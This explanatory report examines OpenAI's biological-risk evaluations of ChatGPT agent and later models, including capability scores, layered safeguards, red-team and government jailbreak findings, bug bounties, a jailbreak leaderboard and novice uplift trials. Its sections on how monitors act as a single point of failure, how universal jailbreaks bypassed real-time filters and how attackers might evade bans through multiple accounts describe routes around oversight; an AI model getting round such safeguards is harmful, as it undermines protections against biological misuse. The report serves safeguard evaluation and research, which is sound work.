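| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Not used | 48.4% | 63.5% |

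OpenAI concludes that Astra is above three of the four thresholds. It is above the tacit knowledge threshold only if refusals count as correct, which is a deliberately cautious assumption. The gap between 63.3% and 90.0% is 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are becoming too easy for current models, and is considering retiring both.

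Scores on the protocol test have barely improved. Astra, a far more capable model than ChatGPT agent, still scores slightly below the median scientist unless its refusals count in its favour. The skill may be hard for language models, some of the questions may be flawed, or the grading may be too strict. Whatever the reason, the agent's weak score in 2025 is not strong evidence that it was harmless.

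More than a year after the decision on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still describes the High label as precautionary and says laboratory studies may change its conclusion. For the Critical level, it uses four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra was below the threshold on all four. It came closest on a test about virus shells used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls most of these thresholds preliminary, and set them partly by surveying outside experts.

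The current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again separates the tests for High from those for Critical. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes some new exploratory tests. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, it carries out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow. These tasks are closer to real research than the 2025 quizzes, and much closer to the agentic work that ChatGPT agent was weak at.

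### SecureBio's reports from 2026

SecureBio has continued to test OpenAI's models before release, now with larger sets of questions and more runs. In April 2026, it tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and became the first OpenAI model to beat every human expert who had taken the test.

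| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (early version) | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | Lower than GPT-6 Astra |

The World-Class Biology scores are for the full set of 96 questions. They aren't comparable with ChatGPT agent's four out of ten, because SecureBio chose those ten questions for being difficult for o3. But the later models clearly have much more of the specialised knowledge that the agent had only begun to retrieve. The scores no longer rise with every release, and some have fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol.

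SecureBio was less certain about agentic work. GPT-5.5 did well on many tasks but refused others so often that SecureBio could not judge its full ability. Some of the refusals still contained part of the answer. Three scientists who questioned the model for about 22 hours thought it probably helped novices less because it tended to withhold practical detail, but might still point experienced people towards promising research directions. The seven experts had seen a similar difference between novices and trained users in ChatGPT agent.

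According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, when Sol had to rebuild biological AI tools from scientific papers, its versions reached on average 82% of the published performance. SecureBio's manual testers found that Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. A year earlier, ChatGPT agent had been unable to install an existing biological program.

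SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up from earlier models. Its most serious finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of one hazardous design task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, but SecureBio warned that a jailbreak might get past the filters, leaving only the model's own refusals as protection.

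## How were the biological safeguards attacked, and what broke?

Red-teamers repeatedly broke early versions of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. UK AISI found seven universal attacks, and sixteen submissions from specialists exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reports that by launch it had patched the seven attacks and fixed or cleared the sixteen submissions. Most of the published results therefore describe a system that OpenAI later changed, and nobody has published a comparable count for the version customers used.

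OpenAI's case for releasing the agent depended on these safeguards, because it was treating the agent as highly capable in biology.

### How the layers worked

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories. Weaponisation covered help unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covered practical help that could serve either a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon. Low-risk dual-use biology covered general scientific explanation.

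OpenAI trained the model to refuse every weaponisation request and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. The model was still allowed to discuss those topics in general terms.

Two further models checked the traffic in case this training failed. A fast topic classifier checked only whether the content concerned biology. If so, it passed the content to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that determined which category a response belonged to and whether the user could see it. If the agent began to answer a high-risk question in too much detail, the classifier should have flagged the content and the monitor should then have blocked the answer.

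Both safeguards ran on all of the agent's traffic, scanning the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and its final answer. Scanning the tool calls was important because an agent can do harmful work with a tool without mentioning it in the answer.

Account enforcement worked more slowly. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, reviewed conversations to find users to ban. In extreme cases OpenAI might notify the police. It also had measures to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, but it does not describe them.

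The last layer was rapid repair. A team collected jailbreak reports from social media, a bug bounty and the agent's own traffic. It tried to reproduce each jailbreak, then patched the monitors or asked for the model to be retrained.

OpenAI acknowledged a gap that would be smaller in an ordinary chatbot. The agent showed its work as it went, so a user might briefly see forbidden information even if the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought this information was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. It also planned a less restricted version for vetted biologists, which would make the agent's security depend partly on theirs.

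### What the scores add up to

OpenAI tested the model's training and the two monitoring models separately, on different material.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 0.879 of responses safe |
| Model training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 of responses safe |
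| Topic classifier | Material representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

OpenAI set both filters to favour recall (the share of relevant items a filter catches) over precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant), accepting that they would sometimes block harmless work.

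A false alarm from the classifier does little harm because it only triggers an unnecessary check by the monitor, but a false alarm from the monitor can keep an honest biologist from getting an answer. About 35% of the monitor's flags were wrong on its test set, but that set was full of borderline cases, so the figure for everyday biology could be quite different. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts, which OpenAI did not do for the agent.

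The agent's training improved on that of o4-mini, a model OpenAI did not consider highly capable in biology. On the specialists' prompts, the agent responded unsafely in 12.1% of cases, compared with 22.1% for o4-mini. On the prompts resembling real traffic, o4-mini responded unsafely in 9.5% of cases, and the agent did so about a third as often.

If the scores can be combined, about 24 of every 1,000 specialist prompts (2.4%) would lead to a harmful response reaching the user. The model would respond unsafely to 121 of the 1,000 prompts. The classifier, with a recall of 0.960, would miss about 5 of those responses and pass 116 to the monitor. The monitor, with a recall of 0.838, would miss about 19 of the 116. Together, the classifier and monitor would miss about 20% of the harmful responses (1 − 0.960 × 0.838).

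This calculation is only an illustration because it assumes that the layers fail independently, and an attacker who hides a request from the model may also hide it from the monitors. OpenAI's published scores are compatible with both a failure rate of 0%, if the monitors caught all 121 unsafe responses, and one of 12.1%, if they missed them all.

The two test sets are also too different to combine. OpenAI measured the classifier's 0.960 recall on ordinary traffic, where most people discussing biology have no reason to disguise it, so recall against a determined attacker was probably lower. The monitor's set was difficult by design, so 0.838 may be too pessimistic for typical requests. But OpenAI built part of that set from jailbreaks it already knew about, and a new attack might work better. The filters also scanned each exchange at several points, so an attacker may have had to get past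 them more than once.

Even a 2.4% success rate per attempt would not mean that one attacker in 42 succeeds, because a harmful project could require many forbidden answers. If it required 20, to use an invented figure, the attacker would need about 42 attempts for each answer and more than 800 altogether, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a user who has one can get the next answer almost as easily as the first. This is why OpenAI made universal jailbreaks its main concern.

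### Sixteen specialists and 179 submissions

Sixteen members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network looked for universal jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards. All had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards before. They tested a pre-release version of the product, which included the model's safety training and early versions of the monitors, and used tools such as the browser in every conversation. Each chose a scoring guide based on one of OpenAI's threat scenarios and tried to score as highly as possible.

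According to OpenAI, the specialists made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 as safe but worth reviewing, 25 of them because the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem before release or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

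OpenAI does not say how many submissions it cleared, so the number of real failures could be anything up to sixteen. It also does not say whether any of the submissions was a universal jailbreak, although finding those was a goal of the campaign.

Of the 179 submissions, 16 (about 9%) reached OpenAI's thresholds. The attack success rate is unknown because the specialists submitted conversations when they thought they had found something, and OpenAI does not report how many attempts they abandoned. The specialists judged 110 submissions unsafe, but at least 94 of those fell below the thresholds. The specialists may have been too strict, or some conversations may have contained forbidden material without giving much practical help. OpenAI has not published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether they were reasonable.

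The difficult prompts on which the model scored 0.879 also came from this campaign. Using them makes the test more realistic than one based on invented attacks, but the test covers only the approaches that 16 people thought of.

### FAR.AI and the single point of failure

FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking the agent over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

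FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made this monitoring a potential single point of failure. An attacker who defeated it would have removed much of the protection, despite the other layers. FAR.AI still preferred monitoring the reasoning to checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal how the model interprets the user's intent.

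FAR.AI's warning matters for the 2.4% calculation because, if one component provides most of the protection, a layer that fails alongside it adds little. The three partial vulnerabilities are encouraging because at least one other layer held in each case. But an attacker might have been able to combine the vulnerabilities, and OpenAI does not say whether FAR.AI tried.

### What UK AISI broke

UK AISI attacked the safeguards for longer and with much better access. It began in May 2025, two months before the agent's release, and continued until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI gave it the policy text, the monitors' reasoning, prototypes of the safeguards, and helpful-only models. OpenAI also switched off some protections on request so the testers could test the others separately, and disabled the system that would have banned UK AISI's accounts.

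UK AISI first tested o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Because the attacks worked on both models, the weaknesses were probably at least partly in their shared safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give UK AISI the updated system for more testing. OpenAI does not give a separate count of US CAISI's biology findings.

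By September 2025, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports covering both the agent and GPT-5. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training for the classifiers. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI says tests of the complete product were especially useful. These revealed configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so a better monitor would not have helped in those cases.

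Universal attacks on the complete system had become much harder to develop by the end. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened", and that finding such an attack now required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. UK AISI could evidently still find them. Its own short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the collaboration and the unusual access but refers readers to the companies for the findings.

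Real attackers could not have read the monitor's reasoning, as UK AISI did, so they might have taken far longer to find some of the seven attacks, or never found them. But UK AISI had a small team and a few months, while many more people can attack a public product for as long as it is available.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the effort needed to break the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second system's required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. It does not name the systems, so neither figure can be attributed to ChatGPT agent.

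In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Xander Davies presents the same two figures and names ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 among the systems his team worked on. He says the team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test. He attributes the improvement to companies' investment in defences. In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were only slightly more robust.

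He also describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The agent's biological safeguards may therefore have been far stronger than its safeguards against other misuse, for which OpenAI had reported no human red teaming. Still, a committed attacker could put in seven hours of work in a single day.

According to AISI, the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. OpenAI therefore could not rely on jailbreaks making the model less useful.

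### Would OpenAI have caught a persistent attacker?

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release, but argued that the remaining risk was acceptable. It assumed in its threat model that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need the agent's help for weeks or months. During that time, it expected to notice the user, ban the account and fix the weakness the user had found.

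OpenAI tested its enforcement process by running two days of red-team traffic through it. The process queued every red-teamer active on those days for high-risk human review, and staff then banned their accounts.

This shows that the process could work from start to finish, but not how well it would have worked against someone trying to avoid notice. Red-teamers send many suspicious requests in a short time, whereas a careful attacker could spread them out. OpenAI does not report how often the process would have flagged honest biologists, how long each ban took, or how many accounts it banned. Even if all 16 specialists had been active and all had been caught, the real miss rate could still be as high as about 17% (at the 95% confidence level).

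Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would work, because users could open more accounts. He thought the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users would not manage to jailbreak the system persistently. OpenAI's threat model lists the use of multiple accounts and the return of banned users as weaknesses an attacker might exploit, but the company has published no test of its countermeasures.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, shares the doubt. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he calls account bans weak because resellers sell replacements cheaply. Anthropic, for example, blocks accounts based in China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without forcing users to prove who they are. ChatGPT agent was available only to paying subscribers, so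 a banned user at least had to pay again.

UK AISI's experience is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. If developing an attack triggers many flags, an attacker whose accounts keep getting banned will need many accounts, and OpenAI may connect them. Each ban also interrupts the work. OpenAI had turned off bans for UK AISI's accounts, so its testers didn't face these obstacles.

But UK AISI triggered the flags it describes while developing an attack. A finished universal jailbreak that evades every real-time filter should trigger few flags or none, so someone who gets one from another person could skip the stage that triggers the most. OpenAI would then have to rely on its slower review of conversations, for which it publishes no detection rate, or on learning about the jailbreak and fixing it. Fixes work better against jailbreaks that people post publicly than against those they keep private.

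OpenAI's claim is therefore fairly convincing for a novice working alone, who would have to find a jailbreak by trial and error under one name. The High threshold mainly concerns this kind of user. The claim is much less convincing for a skilled attacker with many accounts, or for a novice who knows such an attacker. OpenAI has published no figures from the agent's year or so of use that would settle the matter.

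### The bug bounty

OpenAI set up a bounty to find such jailbreaks before malicious users did. Testing began on 29 July 2025, twelve days after the agent's release. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get all ten safety questions answered in a new chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts, and partial successes could earn smaller awards.

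OpenAI chose the participants, some by invitation and others from applications, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all findings. No result appears to be public. Winners were not free to announce a prize, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence of whether OpenAI paid all of it, part of it or nothing.

OpenAI understandably kept the details secret, because anyone could use a published jailbreak to get answers to biological questions. But it could have reported, without revealing how the jailbreak worked, how many people took part and how many of the ten questions they got answered.

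OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered the same main prizes, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. This stricter requirement fitted OpenAI's argument about persistent attackers, since a jailbreak that triggers moderation may not be usable for long.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward may mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted to attract better researchers. Participants still have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the announcement includes no results from the earlier rounds.

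Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers outside such programmes lack a safe and reliable way to report one. This weakens the case for relying on rapid repair, since companies cannot fix jailbreaks they do not know about.

### GPT-5 and the complete bypass

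FAR.AI got further with OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than o3 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. FAR.AI still bypassed all of the real-time safeguards. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after it released the agent.

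It is unclear whether the same attack would have worked on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on the two products as one continuing effort to improve its safeguards, so the products' safeguards probably had much in common. FAR.AI had found only partial vulnerabilities in the agent, but it may have learned from that work and developed a better attack. Neither organisation says whether anyone tried the complete bypass on the agent, which customers were already using.

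The bypass at least partly supports FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure. FAR.AI has not explained how it got past all the layers, so it may have defeated one component the others depended on, or defeated each layer separately. Either way, multiplying the layers' failure rates would have been a poor guide to what a skilled team could do. However, FAR.AI claims to have bypassed only the "real-time" safeguards, not the account review and bans that come later.

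### The 2026 leaderboard

A year after the agent's release, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four companies' leading models under the same conditions. Until then, outsiders had mostly relied on each company's own tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 attacks per model, built mainly from existing methods. The testers combined the methods at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an expert guided the combinations for the other 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking.

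| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack, which is good independent evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had become resistant to common, inexpensive attacks. The results for Grok and Gemini show that the attacks were strong enough to break a leading model.

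The differences between companies were smaller in biology. Timm and colleagues found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 with expert guidance but none for Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was the most vulnerable of the four models overall. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave calls biology the best-defended area, partly because companies started there and partly because acceptable and dangerous requests are easier to tell apart than in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record in biology is therefore less exceptional than its place in the ranking suggests.

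FAR.AI also excluded the attacks most likely to succeed, which are adaptive methods like those UK AISI used against ChatGPT agent. In these, the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The dollar figures apply to someone using FAR.AI's tools, so not everyone could get a jailbreak at those prices.

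If 1,000 random attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI's methods can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the 1,000 attacks were a representative sample, as many as 300,000 working combinations could remain. There may also be none, and an attacker who tried combinations one after another would probably attract attention.

Timm and colleagues recommend several kinds of monitoring, including independent filters on the model's inputs and outputs, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Gleave cautions that each added layer helps less if it tends to fail when the others do. For example, monitors that read a model's internal signals save computing power, but they may all fail together if they depend on the same signals. To get the level of protection in the 2.4% calculation, a company has to build layers that fail for different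 reasons and then test them together.

The leaderboard's first edition predates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, so it does not cover OpenAI's current models. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve.

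## Did the agent help non-biologists in a controlled test?

OpenAI ran one controlled test of whether ChatGPT agent helped non-biologists and found little sign that it did. People with the agent scored about six points higher on one quiz and one point lower on another. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit on the first quiz. The agent also had safeguards in place, so the results are poor evidence of what the underlying model could do.

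### Two one-hour quizzes

OpenAI ran the study in two waves. It first tested the method with experienced members of its Red Teaming Network who had no background in biosafety. The second wave used contractors from a vendor, who had backgrounds in science and engineering fields other than biology and played novices trying to get harmful biological information. All participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent first.

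Each person took two 60-minute quizzes, one about the toxin abrin and one about anthrax. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and the other with the agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. The scoring guide gave partial credit based on how specific and complete an answer was.

The table compares people who took the same quiz with and without the agent. The first two rows are OpenAI's figures, with 95% confidence intervals. The next three follow from those figures.

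| | Abrin quiz | Anthrax quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) |
| Average score with the agent | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |
| Difference in points | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Typical spread of individual scores, in points | 22.7 | 27.1 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| p-value OpenAI reported | 0.95 | 0.99 |

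The quiz with the agent apparently always came second, so practice may have raised those scores or tiredness may have lowered them. OpenAI does not say whether the figures include the first wave.

### What the p-values mean

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A six-point gain is a larger effect when nearly everyone scores within a few points of the average than when scores range from 10% to 90%. As a rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

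OpenAI designed the study to detect a d of 0.6, which it calls a large effect. With groups this size, an ordinary two-sided test would detect a true d of 0.6 a little over 75% of the time, but a true d of 0.25 only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6, not whether it was greater than zero as an ordinary test would, and reported that neither result was significant. A non-significant result is very easy to get on this test, because even a true effect of exactly 0.6 would produce one 95% of the time. On the abrin quiz, people with the agent would have had to outscore the others by about 22 points for the result to be significant.

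The size of the p-values is more informative, and readers can check it using the published intervals. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. On the abrin quiz, this gives a standard deviation of 4.3 × √38 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 13.5 points without the agent and 7.9 × √48 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 27.9 with it. The pooled standard deviation is 22.7, so the 5.8-point difference in averages gives an effect size (d) of 5.8 ÷ 22.7, or about 0.26. For the anthrax quiz, d is −0.9 ÷ 27.1, or about −0.03.

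For the abrin quiz, the standard error of d is roughly √(1/38 + 1/48) ≈ 0.22. The observed effect is about 1.6 standard errors below 0.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.94, or 0.96 allowing for the groups' unequal spreads. For anthrax, the effect is 2.8 standard errors below 0.6 and the p-value is about 0.997. Both p-values are close to those OpenAI reported.

Subtracting each p-value from 1 gives the p-value for the opposite test, whether the effect was smaller than 0.6. The results are about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect, strong in the anthrax test but borderline in the abrin test. The 95% interval for the abrin effect runs from about −0.17 to 0.68, so a d of 0.5, or about 11 extra points, is well within it.

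On the abrin quiz, scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. Perhaps the agent helped some people a great deal and wasted other people's time, in which case the best scores matter more than the average. However, scores also varied widely in both anthrax groups, so the scores of the abrin group without the agent may have been unusually close together. OpenAI has not published the individual scores.

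### A protected product and a paper test

OpenAI gave participants a pre-release version of the product and had trained the agent to refuse the kind of help these quizzes required. A low score with the agent could mean that the model did not know the answer, that it refused, or that a monitor blocked its reply, and the study can't show which. OpenAI presents the study as a test of safeguards, and the protected product was the right one to use for that. The result is weak evidence about the helpful-only version, which outside experts thought could greatly help some users, mainly those with laboratory experience.

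The quiz is also a poor measure of whether someone could make a weapon. It gave partial credit for mostly right answers, but one wrong detail can ruin an experiment. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, handle equipment or work out why something had failed. However, the time limit may have led the quiz to understate how much the agent can help. Participants had an hour for 10 to 15 questions, or four to six minutes each. That is little time for a system that runs chains of searches, and a real attacker would have weeks.

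OpenAI fairly calls the exercise an imperfect proxy that gives "some additional reassurance", but elsewhere in the system card it relies on the result more heavily. One remaining risk it considers is gradual leakage, in which a user asks for slightly more detail each time or combines harmless-looking answers from several sessions. OpenAI believes this risk is low, "as demonstrated by" the novices' failure to do significantly better with the agent than without it.

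A one-hour quiz can't demonstrate that. OpenAI's threat model assumes attackers would use the agent for weeks or months, and leakage is dangerous because it builds up over time. "Significant" here also refers to the unusual 0.6 benchmark. A better test would have given people several weeks with the agent, then scored what they had pieced together.

### Longer tests at a computer

Anthropic had already run longer trials, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections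 to Claude Opus 4. Trials with groups this small can reliably detect only very large effects.

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a broader study. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically each did one longer task under one of the two conditions. The tasks came from eight biology test sets, and people had up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with language models could consult several at once, including o3, which is closely related to the agent.

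The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were about four times higher (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts limited to the internet. On many of the tests the models did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

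The two studies differed in ways that could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues gave people far more time and asked questions that were much harder to answer by searching. Novices without models got about 5% of those questions right, whereas those in OpenAI's study earned around 40% of the available credit. OpenAI's quizzes were also about producing two specific threats, where one would expect the most refusals.

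Models gave no benefit on one of the eight test sets, a virology design task. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and people without models scored slightly higher than people with them (58.2% against 53.4%). A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate the result. Still, it fits SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage over o3 was in finding and combining sources, which is of little use to someone who already has the right source.

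Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The finding does not support that conclusion for ChatGPT agent, because the study did not test the agent's biological monitors, and participants who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some.

AISI found a similar benefit for writing laboratory protocols. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times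 the odds would mean a 54% success rate, which is 2.7 times as high.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Two studies had novices do the laboratory work by hand. The smaller, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. Their task, which took about three days, was to get common bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck.

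The larger study was a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They got safety training but no protocols or technical guidance, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

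Participants with AI could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore came closer than OpenAI's quiz to measuring what the models could do for a novice. The published list of models includes o3 and, from August, GPT-5, but not ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in the trial's fourth week.

| Laboratory result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
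|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Same study: finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues: completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Same study: completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The Los Alamos result is far too small to show whether AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt split at least this favourable to it about a quarter of the time. The team's observations are more useful than the counts. The team also tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. People complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

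Active Site's trial was much larger, but it also had less statistical power than planned because so few people completed the core tasks. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

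The test showed signs of a modest benefit. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than of the comparison group. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group grew less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping.

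Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes some of the failures in the DNA-assembly task to wrong materials or methods, based on the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. Lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't give novices, may therefore explain only part of the low success rates. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those.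 Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group.

Mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice on a step that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial used models of the same generation as ChatGPT agent, so it is reasonable evidence about the agent but much weaker evidence about the models people use now.

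Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on novices' inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor or AI, although doing so is supposed to depend on know-how learned from a mentor. However, about 94% of participants failed to complete all three core tasks.

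OpenAI could hardly have run a trial like this before releasing the agent. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. A company would then sometimes learn only after release that its safeguards were too weak. The co-author thinks this may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. OpenAI could do so because the agent ran on its servers.

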